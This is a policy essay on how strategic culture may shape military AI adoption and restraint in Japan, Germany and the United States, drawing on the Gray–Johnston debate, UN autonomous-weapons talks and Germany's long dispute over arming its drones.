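# How national strategic cultures shape the adoption and restraint of military AI: Japan, Germany and the United States

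## What are strategic culture and military AI?

Strategic culture consists of lasting beliefs and habits, shared in a country or its security institutions, about when and how to use force. Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that forecasts the need for spare parts to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Since the late 1970s, scholars have used strategic culture to explain why countries in similar positions arm and fight differently. If this explanation is right, a country's beliefs about force should also have some influence on which new weapons it builds, buys and is willing to outlaw.

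Japan and West Germany both came out of the Second World War with a strong antimilitarism, meaning a distrust of armed force and of the military as a tool of policy. Both countries are still known for it, unlike the United States. Japan and Germany have taken different sides at the United Nations on how to regulate autonomous weapons, even though the simplest forecast from culture would group them together on military AI, apart from the United States. Culture may matter little here, or "antimilitarism" may cover two rather different things. Postwar history gives some reason to think the latter.

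### Where the idea comes from

The term "strategic culture" comes from nuclear planning. In the 1970s, American strategists were working on doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which each side would fire a few weapons at chosen targets and hold back the rest. Such a war stays limited only if both sides hold back, and American analysts mostly assumed that Soviet leaders understood deterrence as they did. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the research organization RAND, Jack Snyder (1977) argued that history, institutions and politics had given Soviet leaders their own way of thinking about nuclear weapons. Because it clashed with American notions of mutual restraint, he argued, Soviet leaders might not hold back.

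Snyder qualified the argument in ways that later users of the term have sometimes forgotten. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and circumstances changed, and that in a real crisis the temptations and constraints of the moment might also affect decisions, whatever the doctrine. All three caveats apply when using culture to forecast what a government will do with a new kind of weapon.

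Others soon applied the idea to the United States itself. The strategist Colin Gray wrote about an American "style" in strategy, and the Hudson Institute (1981), a think tank, studied both American and Soviet strategic culture for the Defense Nuclear Agency. By the 1990s scholars were applying the concept to whole countries and to every use of force. The anthropologist Lawrence Kuznar (2023) reviewed this literature in *Strategic Culture* and offered a definition meant to capture what most scholars now accept: the beliefs, experiences, assumptions, attitudes and patterned behaviors that shape how an actor sees its security interests and what it prefers to do about them.

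That definition is broad, and it counts past behavior as part of the culture that is supposed to explain behavior, which is one reason scholars dispute whether the theory can be tested. It also doesn't specify whose culture it describes. *The Devil You Know*, an essay on German and Russian strategic culture, points out that a strategic culture can belong to a small circle in government as easily as to the public. A country may therefore have two strategic cultures, as when most voters dislike armed drones but the defense ministry, which controls the budget, is enthusiastic about them.

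### Japan and Germany after 1945

Much of the thinking about antimilitarism in Germany and Japan goes back to the political scientist Thomas Berger, in *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan*. Writing in the mid-1990s, Berger observed that outsiders had expected West Germany and Japan since the 1950s to build armed forces to match their growing wealth, but the two countries had kept declining to do so. His best example is the Gulf War of 1991. German and Japanese leaders and security experts thought it vital to take part because they feared that heavy American casualties might turn the United States toward isolation and endanger the protection it gave both countries. Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands sent small symbolic forces. Germany and Japan had more at stake in the American alliance, but they stayed out of the fighting because opinion at home ruled it out. Free-riding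 does not explain their decision, because a government that only wanted to keep American protection at little expense would have sent a few ships.

Berger attributes the power of domestic opinion to postwar politics. Defeat alone does not explain it, since Germany had also lost in 1918 and had not become antimilitarist. After 1945, the American occupiers set out to discredit the old armed forces. So did the new democratic leaders, including conservatives, who blamed the military for wrecking democracy before the war. When the Cold War began, the United States pressed Japan and West Germany to rearm, and their governments had to persuade publics that hated the idea. They compromised by creating limited, visibly defensive armed forces under strict civilian control.

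To make the compromise acceptable, leaders tied it to a new picture of the nation. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer presented West Germany as a country that had finally anchored itself in the West. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru presented Japan as a "merchant nation" that would trade and leave power politics to others. Both countries built laws and government offices around these bargains, which made the bargains hard to undo. A generation later, politicians took for granted what their predecessors had negotiated.

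On this account, antimilitarism began as a political settlement and later became a habit, and it has little to do with national temperament. Such a settlement can break down, but Berger expected quick change only after a severe shock, such as an attack on a German or Japanese city, or the collapse of the American alliance together with a new threat. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was neither of these, yet Germany and Japan have both been rearming since. *Reluctant Warriors*, a later book that Berger wrote with Sakaki, Maull and colleagues, allows for more change. It treats culture as a stock of ideas that politicians reinterpret as circumstances change, so a leader who wants a more active military policy can present it as what the old principles now require. I suspect most historians would find this more realistic, but it also makes it easier for the theory to fit whatever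 happens.

In Japan the settlement limited what kind of armed forces the country may have. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war, the threat or use of force, and the keeping of armed forces "or other war potential". Japan still has armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, because its governments have read the article as leaving a right of self-defense. For most of the postwar period they also read it as forbidding Japan to fight for an ally under attack. The "exclusively defensive" policy grew out of these readings. Under it, Japan uses force only after an attack and only as far as defense requires, and keeps only the weapons that such a defense needs. Berger writes that during the Cold War, Japanese planners thought of their own forces as the shield and the American forces as the spear. They bought antisubmarine and air defense systems but went without aerial refueling and helicopter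 carriers, which might have looked offensive.

The Japanese rule classifies weapons as offensive or defensive, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides to fire. An automatic gun that protects a ship therefore satisfies the rule more easily than a piloted bomber.

German antimilitarism has a different emphasis. The slogan "never again war" draws its moral force from the crimes of the Nazi state as much as from the defeat, and Article 26 of the Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, outlaws preparation for a war of aggression. The main legal check on using the armed forces, though, is that parliament must approve, a condition Germans call the parliamentary reservation. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court held that German forces may take part in operations outside the NATO area, including combat, if parliament approves and Germany acts with other countries. According to Sakaki and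 colleagues, the ruling largely ended the legal argument in Germany, and later debates over interventions were about morality, whereas in Japan the constitutional argument never stopped.

The second condition, acting with others, fits an older habit. West Germany had Soviet forces on its border and feared that the United States might abandon it, so it bound itself into NATO and the European institutions as tightly as it could. Japan, an island facing a smaller threat, feared that its ally would drag it into another war like Korea or Vietnam, so it kept more distance. Sakaki and colleagues borrow the labels "instinctive multilateralism" for Germany's approach and "one-country pacifism" for Japan's.

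Germany and Japan distrusted their militaries for different reasons and controlled them in different ways. Germans remembered a small professional army that had stood apart from society and helped bring down the Weimar Republic, so they brought back conscription and trained recruits in democratic values. The Japanese remembered a mass army with deep roots in society, so they kept the new one separate from society and put civilian officials in charge of it.

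Even so, the German and Japanese publics were similar in their wish for restraint. Sakaki and colleagues cite 2015 polls in which 69 percent of Germans and 68 percent of Japanese wanted their country to limit its military role. The two countries differ in what they built on that wish. A wish for restraint also does not always rule out force. *The Devil You Know* notes that German leaders made a moral case for joining NATO's campaign over Kosovo in 1999. "Never again" can mean refusing to go to war or refusing to stand by during mass murder, and these two meanings can call for opposite policies.

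### American confidence in technology

The trait of U.S. strategic culture most relevant to military AI is a faith in machines. NIPP (2024), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, quotes the strategist Thomas Mahnken's judgment that no nation in recent history has put more emphasis on technology in planning and waging war. The paper traces this to the settlement of a vast frontier, where people needed machines to master the land and came to believe that the right machinery could overcome any challenge. In war, this belief includes a willingness to spend money and equipment to save soldiers' lives. Uncrewed weapons are a very clear example because they put equipment at risk in place of soldiers.

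Other writers describe much the same trait but explain it a little differently. Dima Adamski, in *The US Revolution in Military Affairs*, lists an "engineering approach" to security among the main features of American strategic culture. He uses such features to explain how the US defense community approached the revolution in military affairs, the change in warfare that followed from precision weapons, sensors and computer networks. Jeannie Johnson, in *Fit for Future Conflict*, argues that traits like these persist because they brought Americans success at formative moments. Her explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one, which is that a rich country with a large technology industry will tend to fight with technology whatever its citizens believe, and they will come to believe in technology if the country wins.

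The American case is also hard to compare with the other two because Japanese and German antimilitarism is a view about whether to use force, while American confidence in technology is a view about what to use it with. A country could hold both views. For example, a public that dreads military casualties might welcome robots for the same reason an American general does.

### What "restraint" can mean

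People who call Japan or Germany restrained may mean that the country uses force less, buys fewer weapons, or binds itself by law. These often go together, but a country can do one without the others.

Countries with much in common can differ in their use of force. According to *Reluctant Warriors*, Japan sent 650 troops to Iraq on a tightly limited humanitarian mission, while South Korea, another American ally in the same region, sent 3,600 combat troops. West Germany's reluctance to fight evidently did not prevent it from building a strong army or selling arms. During the Cold War, it kept its soldiers inside the NATO area but maintained a large, modern conscript army because it expected to have to defend itself at home. It also became a major arms exporter by the end of the Cold War, at a time when Japan came close to banning arms exports altogether.

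Law is the hardest of the three to assess, since a country can bind itself at home or abroad. Japan could, in principle, lift the Article 9 limit by itself. A legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol, would bind Japan and any rivals that joined it, while a political declaration would create no legal obligation. A government might therefore own no autonomous weapons and still oppose a treaty, because it wants to keep the option open or stay close to an ally. Another might buy thousands of drones and support a treaty, hoping that it will also constrain its enemies. A claim that Japan is "more restrained" than Germany needs to specify in which respect.

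### The range of military AI

The term "military AI" also needs to be broken down into categories, mainly by how close a use is to killing and how much people delegate to the machine.

The US Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) is near the harmless end of the range of military AI. It analyzes maintenance records and sensor data to find aircraft parts that are likely to fail, so that crews can replace them before they break. A person decides what to do with its recommendations.

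Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is at the other end. It is an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. A crew launches Harpy toward a region where they expect enemy air defenses. The drone searches for radar signals, compares them with the types in its memory, and dives into a radar that matches. Nobody has to approve that particular target, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, meaning that once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Harpy dates from well before the present wave of machine learning, so autonomous weapons do not depend on any recent advance. Newer AI could let weapons recognize things much harder to identify than a radar beam, such as a particular kind of vehicle or a person.

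Systems between these two can rank high on one measure and low on the other. Software that reroutes supply trucks without human checks makes many decisions itself but is far from killing. Software that marks a shape in drone video as a probable missile launcher is close to killing, but on paper it decides little because an officer must confirm the target. In practice, an officer with ten seconds per target and a long list may confirm whatever appears on the screen. A rule that requires human approval can thus leave most of the real decision to the software, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such a system.

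Diplomats debating the human role use two competing phrases. "Human control" usually implies the stricter requirement, that a person can direct and stop the weapon's use of force. "Human judgment" is looser, and a commander's considered decision to launch may satisfy it. A Harpy crew that has studied the area and chosen when to launch has exercised judgment, but it is much more doubtful that the crew controls which radar the drone hits.

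### The forum in Geneva

The main forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, but this is more a custom than a rule. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, explains that the delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and that their successors treated this as a precedent. The UN's lawyers said in 1995 that members were free to choose another procedure. When consensus blocked bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of those bans negotiated treaties outside the convention, without the objectors.

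Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons, which UN texts call "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts possible rules. One prominent proposal, the two-tier approach, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Members drafting the rules disagree about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. Russia holds that IHL already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments say it was not written with automated targeting in mind.

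In November 2026 the consensus rule again let a few military powers among the convention's 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, block a mandate for treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the GGE until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

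The rule also makes it harder to infer what governments believe from their stated positions. A government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can keep quiet while the United States or Russia blocks it. Others may praise the idea knowing that they will not have to sign anything soon.

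## What does strategic culture predict, and what would refute it?

Inferring beliefs from conduct is risky, and not only at the UN. Since the mid-1990s, scholars of strategic culture have argued about whether their theory amounts to more than such inference. The main opponents in this debate are Colin Gray, one of the founders of the field, and Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China.

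### The Gray–Johnston debate

Johnston argued that the founders defined strategic culture too broadly. Their definitions included thought, action, technology, geography, ideology and past behavior, which left almost nothing outside the culture to test as a competing explanation. He called such definitions "unfalsifiable and untestable". In his own work on Ming dynasty China, he limited strategic culture to ideas and then asked whether those ideas affected what the dynasty did.

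Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, rejected that separation, comparing it to a doctor treating body and mind as entirely separable. Ideas shape what armies do, and the next generation draws its ideas from that experience. His best example is Britain, by habit a sea power, which fought as a major land power on the European continent from 1916 to 1918. Gray conceded that culture does not explain why Britain did this, but he thought it explains why the role felt so alien to the British and why many of them decided afterwards that they should never do it again. On this view, culture is much more useful for interpreting conduct than for forecasting it.

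Johnston (1999) replied in *Strategic cultures revisited* that he and Gray agreed on a great deal, but he did not concede the main point. Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, summarizes Johnston's argument that if Britain could act against its culture, something other than culture moved it, and the only way to find out what is to test the possible causes against each other. Poore defends Gray by going further than Gray did. He argues that geography and weapons mean nothing until people interpret them, so culture goes "all the way down", and he accepts that this is a tautology. The position is consistent, but if every decision on military AI is cultural by definition, then the German and American decisions are equally cultural and the theory cannot explain why they differ.

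Poore also has a fair objection to Johnston, that nobody has shown how to measure a culture or explain why one set of beliefs prevails over another. Gray admitted that his early work had sometimes been "perilously tautological" and advised readers to look for an accommodation between the two approaches. In a later essay, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026), he wrote that whether to count behavior as culture matters to hardly anyone but theory builders.

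He may be right for an officer trying to understand a foreign army. Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, sides with Johnston for a practical reason. Governments are interested in strategic culture because they hope to predict what other countries will do next, and if the theory can't help them do that, its advocates should admit it. Twomey asks which choices, for which nations, "are beyond the pale". Anyone asking whether inherited beliefs predict policy on military AI faces the same question, and needs to treat the beliefs separately from the policy.

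### Breaking the circle

An explanation based on strategic culture can't be refuted if analysts can adjust it to fit any decision. For example, an analyst might say that a state turned down an armed drone because it is antimilitarist, and then cite the refusal as evidence of antimilitarism. If the state buys the same drone two years later to protect its patrols, the analyst can say that antimilitarists care about defense. If it buys the drone for raids abroad instead, the analyst can say that the culture has changed.

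The solution starts with evidence about the culture that predates the decision and is separate from it. Johnston (2023), in the lecture slides *Caveat Emptor*, suggests asking how common people think conflict is, how far they think one side's gain must be the other's loss, and how well they think violence works. A group is "hyper-militarist" if it answers "high" to all three and "hyper-pacifist" if it answers "low" to all three. The evidence comes from metaphors, favorite historical analogies such as Munich or Vietnam, and claims about cause and effect that everyone repeats, such as "if you want peace, prepare for war". Claims that never appear are evidence too, because they show what people fail to consider.

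Schoolbooks, officers' manuals and old parliamentary debates could all provide independent evidence of strategic culture, but speeches about the drone could not, because they are part of the decision being explained. Japan and Germany are good cases because neither their constitutions, which date from the 1940s, nor Berger's account of their antimilitarism, from the 1990s, was written with AI in mind.

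An analyst should also say in advance what would count against the theory. Gray wrote that culture changes slowly, and that anyone who thinks it can change substantially from one decade to the next should find another word for it. By that standard, a change of culture in 2022 cannot explain a purchase in 2023. Sakaki and colleagues favor the more flexible view that politicians reinterpret old principles. That view can still be tested if the new interpretation appears in public debate before the purchase and rules something out.

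Finally, a test needs cases in which strategic culture and rival causes would lead to different outcomes. Twomey criticizes much of the literature for not using such cases. Postwar Japan's pacifism is a standard example of strategic culture, but as an island allied with a superpower, Japan had good reason to keep its forces small whatever its citizens believed. He raises the same objection to using the American preference for technology over manpower as an example.

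Twomey is less critical of studies of single organizations. He cites Elizabeth Kier's work on the British and French armed forces before the Second World War and Jeffrey Legro's on chemical weapons, submarine warfare and strategic bombing during it. In both, the military's choices differed from those a rational calculation of advantage would have produced, and its own culture explains the difference. But in his own two studies of China, on its North Korea policy and its nuclear strategy, Twomey looked for the influence of several deep-rooted cultural themes and found that none mattered. This result counts against the theory, but it also shows that the theory can fail a test.

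### The model study: precision weapons in three countries

*The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), by Dima Adamsky (also spelled Adamski), is the closest thing to a model for a study of military AI. It compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel adopted precision-guided weapons. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, recounts how poorly trained Egyptian troops used such weapons in the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to destroy much better trained Israeli forces from a distance. Armies on both sides of the Cold War studied the result.

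The Soviet Union, the United States and Israel took up the theory and the weapons in different orders. Soviet theorists were the first to conclude that precision weapons and information technology would change the nature of war. They expected that a defender could cripple an attack before it began, and that battles would depend more on disrupting the enemy's movement and communications than on breaking through a front line. The Soviet Union could not build what the theory called for. The United States could, but for about a decade American officers treated the weapons as a better way to carry out existing tasks, and they began to think along Soviet lines only around the end of the Cold War. Israel used the weapons in this new way in Lebanon in 1982, before either of the others had done so in battle, but it developed a theory of them only after both had.

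Adamsky attributes the difference to habits of thought. He borrows a distinction from cultural psychology between "high-context" cultures, whose members tend to see events as parts of a connected whole, and "low-context" cultures, whose members take problems one at a time. On this account, Soviet officers could imagine the new kind of war before they had the equipment for it, whereas the Americans built that equipment without foreseeing how it would change warfare.

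Adamsky's design has two strengths. His evidence about how people think comes from outside the arms decisions he wants to explain. He also compares the order of events, which depends less on a country's wealth than the number of weapons does.

The execution of Adamsky's study is weaker. Crosbie (2010), in the review *Dima Adamsky, The Culture of Military Innovation*, points out that a small group in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment thought much as the Soviet theorists did and gained considerable power. That is hard to explain if American culture prevents such thinking. The measure of culture also seems imprecise, since Crosbie takes Adamsky to group Israel with the Soviet Union, while Farley takes him to group it with the United States.

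Farley doubts that the theory could have predicted any of this, and he adds that the cases are not independent. The Soviets were reacting to American weapons, the Americans learned from Soviet journals, and the Israelis followed both. A simpler explanation also fits the Soviet case. The army was the intended target of the American weapons and could not match them, so it had good reason to think hard about them early.

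The order of events is still a useful test. If antimilitarism matters, we would expect an antimilitarist country to debate a military AI system and write rules for it before buying it. We would expect a country with great confidence in technology to buy first and write the rules once problems appear.

### How culture could affect a decision

A belief can influence a purchase in several ways, and each should leave a trace in the record.

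Culture may screen out an option so early that nobody proposes it. The evidence for this is an omission, as when similar countries debate a weapon that one country's planning papers never mention. A lack of money or need produces the same omission, so it counts as evidence only where the country could afford the weapon and had a use for it. Screening also works only if the planners themselves hold the cultural belief. Twomey argues that armed forces, which train and promote their own people, have more unified cultures than nations do. This is a problem for an explanation based on antimilitarism, because the armed forces, with their more unified culture, may be the group that least shares the public's distrust of force.

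A government that does want the weapon has to describe it in terms the public finds legitimate. Strategic culture shows in that description, as when one government presents a drone as protection for its soldiers and another presents the same drone as a better way to kill. But Twomey notes that leaders can pick whichever national tradition suits a choice they made for other reasons. The description is therefore better evidence of culture's influence when it also affects policy, for instance if the government that called its drone protective then forbids missions that protect nobody.

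Antimilitarism can also make a decision politically risky, even for leaders who don't share it. Sakaki and colleagues argue that such leaders still have to bargain with coalition partners and opposition parties who do, and that the constraint is strongest when it threatens a leader's re-election or chances of getting a policy adopted. Evidence of this would include canceled votes, concessions, and decisions put off until after an election. Their comparison of troop deployments with arms exports suggests a further test. Export decisions need no parliamentary approval in either country, and governments there face much less pressure to justify them. If political risk is what restrains leaders, restraint should be strongest where parliament votes and weakest where a ministry can decide alone. Parliament may never vote separately on software that is bought as part of a larger contract.

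This arguing often causes delay, which shows up as a long gap between the military's request and the government's approval. Slow bureaucracies delay everything, so the fair comparison is with routine purchases by the same ministry, such as trucks. A country that buys a weapon ten years after its allies will look unrestrained to anyone who only checks what it owns today, even though culture may have caused the delay.

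Gray argues that the more hurried a decision is, the more people rely on "cultural instinct", because they have no time to study the case. If so, the decisions Germany and Japan made in haste after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 should show old habits more clearly than their earlier programs do. An explanation based on threat implies the opposite, that sudden danger overrides old habits.

### The predictions

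If antimilitarism decides policy on military AI, Japan and Germany should both have stricter national rules than the United States, buy armed and autonomous systems later and in smaller numbers, and be readier at the UN to accept a legally binding instrument. The gap should also be wider for armed systems than for maintenance software, because antimilitarism is an objection to force and gives no reason to avoid software that forecasts the need for spare parts. If Japan and Germany trail the United States as far in maintenance software as in armed drones, money or industry is a likelier cause than antimilitarism.

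A more refined prediction distinguishes Japan's antimilitarism from Germany's. Japan has a rule against offensive weapons, so it should readily accept autonomous systems for defense but hesitate over long-range strike systems. Because Germany emphasizes parliament's role and cooperation with partners, it should attach conditions to use, prefer joint programs and want common international rules.

Rival explanations lead to different predictions. If threats drive policy, nearby danger should matter more than history, and Japan and Germany should both loosen their rules and buy more as Russia, China and North Korea become more menacing. If alliances drive policy, both should stay close to American practice. Japan should stay closer, because Sakaki and colleagues find that it depends more on its bilateral alliance with the United States, while Germany has gained somewhat more autonomy within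 a multilateral framework.

If industrial interests shape policy, governments should protect what their companies make and sell, and Germany should be more permissive than Japan because it has a longer record as an arms exporter. A manpower explanation would instead require that armed forces unable to find enough recruits turn to machines that need fewer people. It leads to few predictions about treaties, except that a government short of soldiers will not want to give up the machines that replace them.

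| If this decides | National rules | Purchases | Position at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared antimilitarism | Japan and Germany both stricter than the United States | Both later and smaller in armed and autonomous systems, with little gap in logistics software | Both readier than the United States to accept a binding instrument |
| Two different antimilitarisms | Japan limits offensive weapons; Germany ties use to parliament and partners | Japan accepts defensive autonomy early; Germany prefers joint programs after long debate | Germany seeks common rules; Japan relies more on its own |
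| Threat | Rules loosen as danger grows | Buying speeds up after shocks and fits the likely enemy | Both resist limits that Russia or China would escape |
| Alliance | Rules resemble those of allies, above all the United States | Systems that work with American forces | Japan close to the United States; Germany freer to side with European partners |
| Industry | Looser where companies make and export the systems, so Germany looser than Japan | Home-made systems first, with a wide gap to the United States even in software | Germany closer than Japan to the United States |
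| Manpower | Looser for machines that replace people | Labor-saving systems first, most of all where recruits are scarce | No clear prediction, except resistance to limits on those machines |

Japan and Germany have already taken different sides at the UN, which counts against the simple version of the theory. That version would be refuted if their rules and purchases also differed from each other as much as either country's differ from the American ones. The split at the UN is not evidence for the refined version, which could have been designed to fit it, so that version's forecasts about rules and purchases are a better test. A single contrary purchase would not refute either version, because a belief may only make a decision more or less likely, but a theory has failed if each purchase has to be explained away separately.

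The alliance explanation and the refined cultural explanation both predict that, at the UN, Germany will be closer to supporting common rules and Japan will be closer to the United States. Their predictions differ if the United States changes its position. Japan should move soon afterwards if the alliance determines its position, but should stay roughly where it was if its position rests on its own beliefs.

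### What three countries can't settle

The United States is a poor test case for strategic culture. It is richer than Japan and Germany, has the largest technology industry and the most military commitments abroad, and has no antimilitarist settlement to overcome. Nearly every explanation predicts that it would adopt military AI early, so early adoption is weak evidence for any of them. The United States is more useful as a baseline for comparison with Japan and Germany.

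The comparison of Japan and Germany also has a flaw, because the United States helped create the antimilitarism of both. Sakaki and colleagues treat the alliance as equally important as culture, and it may be impossible to say exactly how much each contributed to a given decision.

One remedy is to compare countries that are more alike, as *Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, a University of Tartu thesis, does with Germany and Britain. Another is to stop treating each country as a single case. Johnston warns against national labels such as "Chinese strategic culture" and describes three competing strategic cultures within China, ranging from an expectation of constant struggle to trust in trade and international institutions. Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, likewise expect culture to shape military AI at the organizational and international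 levels as well as the national one.

A defense ministry, a governing party and the voters can therefore count as separate cases. So can the same ministry before and after 2022, or its decisions on a weapon and on a maintenance program. Comparing cases within one country holds much of its wealth, geography and history constant. Following a long dispute over one weapon year by year can provide more of these comparisons than counting what three countries own.

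## What did the decisions on armed drones show?

Germany, Japan and the United States have already faced a similar decision over remotely piloted armed drones. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a crew on the ground flies them and chooses when to fire, but German critics opposed them partly because they expected armed drones to lead to autonomous weapons. All three governments eventually chose to have armed drones, so comparing their decisions can show how far antimilitarism held Germany and Japan back, and for how long.

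### American adoption after 2001

The United States first had armed drones in 2001, three years before Israel and seven before Britain (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, 2025). In the summer of 2001, the American government was still calling Israel's drone attacks on Palestinian commanders illegitimate, according to *Combat Drones* (2013), a paper by Dickow and Linnenkamp for the German think tank SWP. After September 11, American intelligence agencies adopted the same method against suspected terrorists. They later used it in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the government did not officially confirm these operations until April 2012.

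This is roughly the order of events one would expect from a country confident in technology. However, a country that had just lost nearly 3,000 people in an attack might have done the same whatever its culture.

### Germany's first calls for armed drones

The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, had flown the unarmed Israeli Heron 1 over Afghanistan since 2010. Allied armed drones also helped German soldiers there. In a written answer to parliament, the federal government said these drones had fired in support of German troops twice (Bundesregierung, 2013).

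In the summer of 2012, Defense Minister Thomas de Maizière began asking for Germany to have its own armed drones. The military argument was that the crew of an unarmed Heron drone could only watch if they saw an ambush. De Maizière told a newspaper that a combat drone was an "ethically neutral" weapon and that he wanted to start buying them in 2014 or 2015.

The Social Democrats (SPD), then in opposition, replied in April 2013 with a parliamentary motion, *Für eine umfassende Debatte zum Thema Kampfdrohnen* ("For a comprehensive debate on combat drones"). They wanted the government to buy no armed drones until it had answered every legal, ethical and security question. They argued that the Bundeswehr had no capability gap to fill, that armed drones might make it easier to resort to force, and that programmers could soon enable drones to find targets on their own. They wrote that only people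 should decide to fire and that international law should ban automated armed systems. A month later the government replied that it had made no final decision and that the matter needed a broad public debate.

Dickow and Linnenkamp argued in more detail that drones would become more autonomous without anyone having to decide in favor of autonomous weapons. Drones already collected more sensor data than a whole team could evaluate in real time, so armed forces would need software to do it. Faster drones would have to react before signals could travel by satellite to a pilot and back, so more of the control would move on board. In the end a person would only accept or reject the machine's proposals, without being able to tell how it had arrived at them.

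They therefore wanted Germany to keep weapons off its drones and accept the loss in capability. But unarmed drones can still help carry out attacks. The crew of the Heron TP, which Germany later leased, can use its laser to mark a target for fighter jets or artillery. Dickow and Linnenkamp acknowledged that people were already losing their role in decisions where unarmed drones worked with weapons on other platforms.

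### An armable drone without missiles

The defense committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a hearing in 2014, and from early 2016 Defense Minister Ursula von der Leyen pushed to lease the Heron TP, a drone large enough to carry missiles. The SPD, by then the junior partner in Angela Merkel's government, opposed the lease in the 2017 election campaign. It accepted the lease in the coalition agreement of March 2018, on the condition that the Bundestag would decide on weapons separately, after a detailed assessment covering international law, constitutional law and ethics (agreement reproduced in Frey, 2021).

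On June 13, 2018, the Bundestag's budget committee set aside €895 million for the lease, according to Deutsche Welle's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018). Tobias Lindner of the Greens called the promised debate a "farce" because the plan already included €50 million for arming the drones. Germany thus had the aircraft its military wanted, but without the missiles. This was close to what Dickow and Linnenkamp had recommended, except that they had proposed deliberately renouncing the weapons, while the coalition had agreed to postpone them.

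### The refusal of December 2020

The defense ministry held its own series of debates and reported its conclusions to parliament in July 2020 in *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020). Its main example was an attack on the German camp in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on August 31, 2019. The crew of a Heron 1 drone watched Taliban fighters set up a launch site and fire eight rockets, four of which landed inside the camp. The crew's warning helped prevent casualties, but the ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers at once. Critics answered that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014, so the Bundeswehr did not need armed drones.

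The ministry told critics who feared a step toward autonomy that pilots control these drones at all times and that people would always decide whether to fire. This was true of the Heron TP, but the critics were worried about what would follow it. Under the ministry's proposed rules, crews would work in the area of operations, unlike some other countries' crews, and an officer advised by a lawyer would normally have to approve each strike. The Bundestag would have to consent to the deployment, and killings outside the law would be forbidden.

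The SPD first signaled agreement to armed drones but refused in December 2020. Its co-leader Norbert Walter-Borjans said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, and that parliament had not debated the matter enough. DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) reports that this baffled many people, even opponents of armed drones, because the debate had gone on for years. Merkel's Christian Democrats, the pro-business FDP and the far-right AfD wanted armed drones, while the Greens and the Left Party opposed them. The SPD was split. Eva Högl, an SPD politician and the parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, thought armed drones would make soldiers safer, and Fritz Felgentreu resigned as the party's defense spokesman, according to World BEYOND War's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020).

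The refusal came without a committee vote. According to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022), a chronology critical of the purchase, the defense ministry had prepared the contract, but the finance ministry, under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, did not forward the request to the committees.

Some observers doubted that the refusal had much to do with drones. Internationale Politik Quarterly, a foreign policy magazine, saw it as positioning before the September 2021 election, and the Polish research institute PISM described security policy as an important part of the SPD's attempt to rebuild its identity. Even if they were right, antimilitarism still mattered, because a party looking for votes would have little reason to block armed drones unless it thought many Germans disliked them.

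### Approval with conditions

In March 2021 the SPD's leadership appointed a project group under a former justice minister, Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Its report, SPD (2021), is dated October 12, 2021, shortly after the election and four months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The group's recommendation was that Germany could consider arming its drones to protect soldiers on missions abroad. Two members dissented. The report lists the danger of a move toward fully automated weapons among the main objections to arming drones, which it calls weighty.

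The SPD group was ready to accept armed drones under strict conditions. Germany would have to explicitly forbid extralegal killings and reject fully automated drones, and the government would have to publish binding rules of use. Each parliamentary mandate for a mission would have to mention armed drones, and those deciding on a strike would have to be in the area of operations. To prevent the autonomous weapons that might follow armed drones, the group also wanted the next government to support negotiations in Geneva on a legally binding ban.

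Scholz became chancellor in December 2021, leading a coalition with the Greens and the FDP. The coalition agreement already provided for arming the drones (Overt Defense, 2022), but resistance inside the SPD continued. At a congress on December 11, the party's youth wing attacked this part of the agreement and made the party executive take up the matter again, according to press reports collected by Rassbach in *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen auf dem Bundesparteitag*.

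On April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's defense and budget committees approved the purchase of 140 drone missiles for €152 million. Sixty were for training and 80 for possible combat, as Bloomberg reported in *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022). The draft resolution required explicit parliamentary approval for combat use, placed the crews in the area of operations, and ruled out targeted killings. The Christian Democrat Thorsten Frei welcomed the decision in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* (2022), but said the SPD's change of course was not credible and called its conditions a declaration of distrust in the Bundeswehr.

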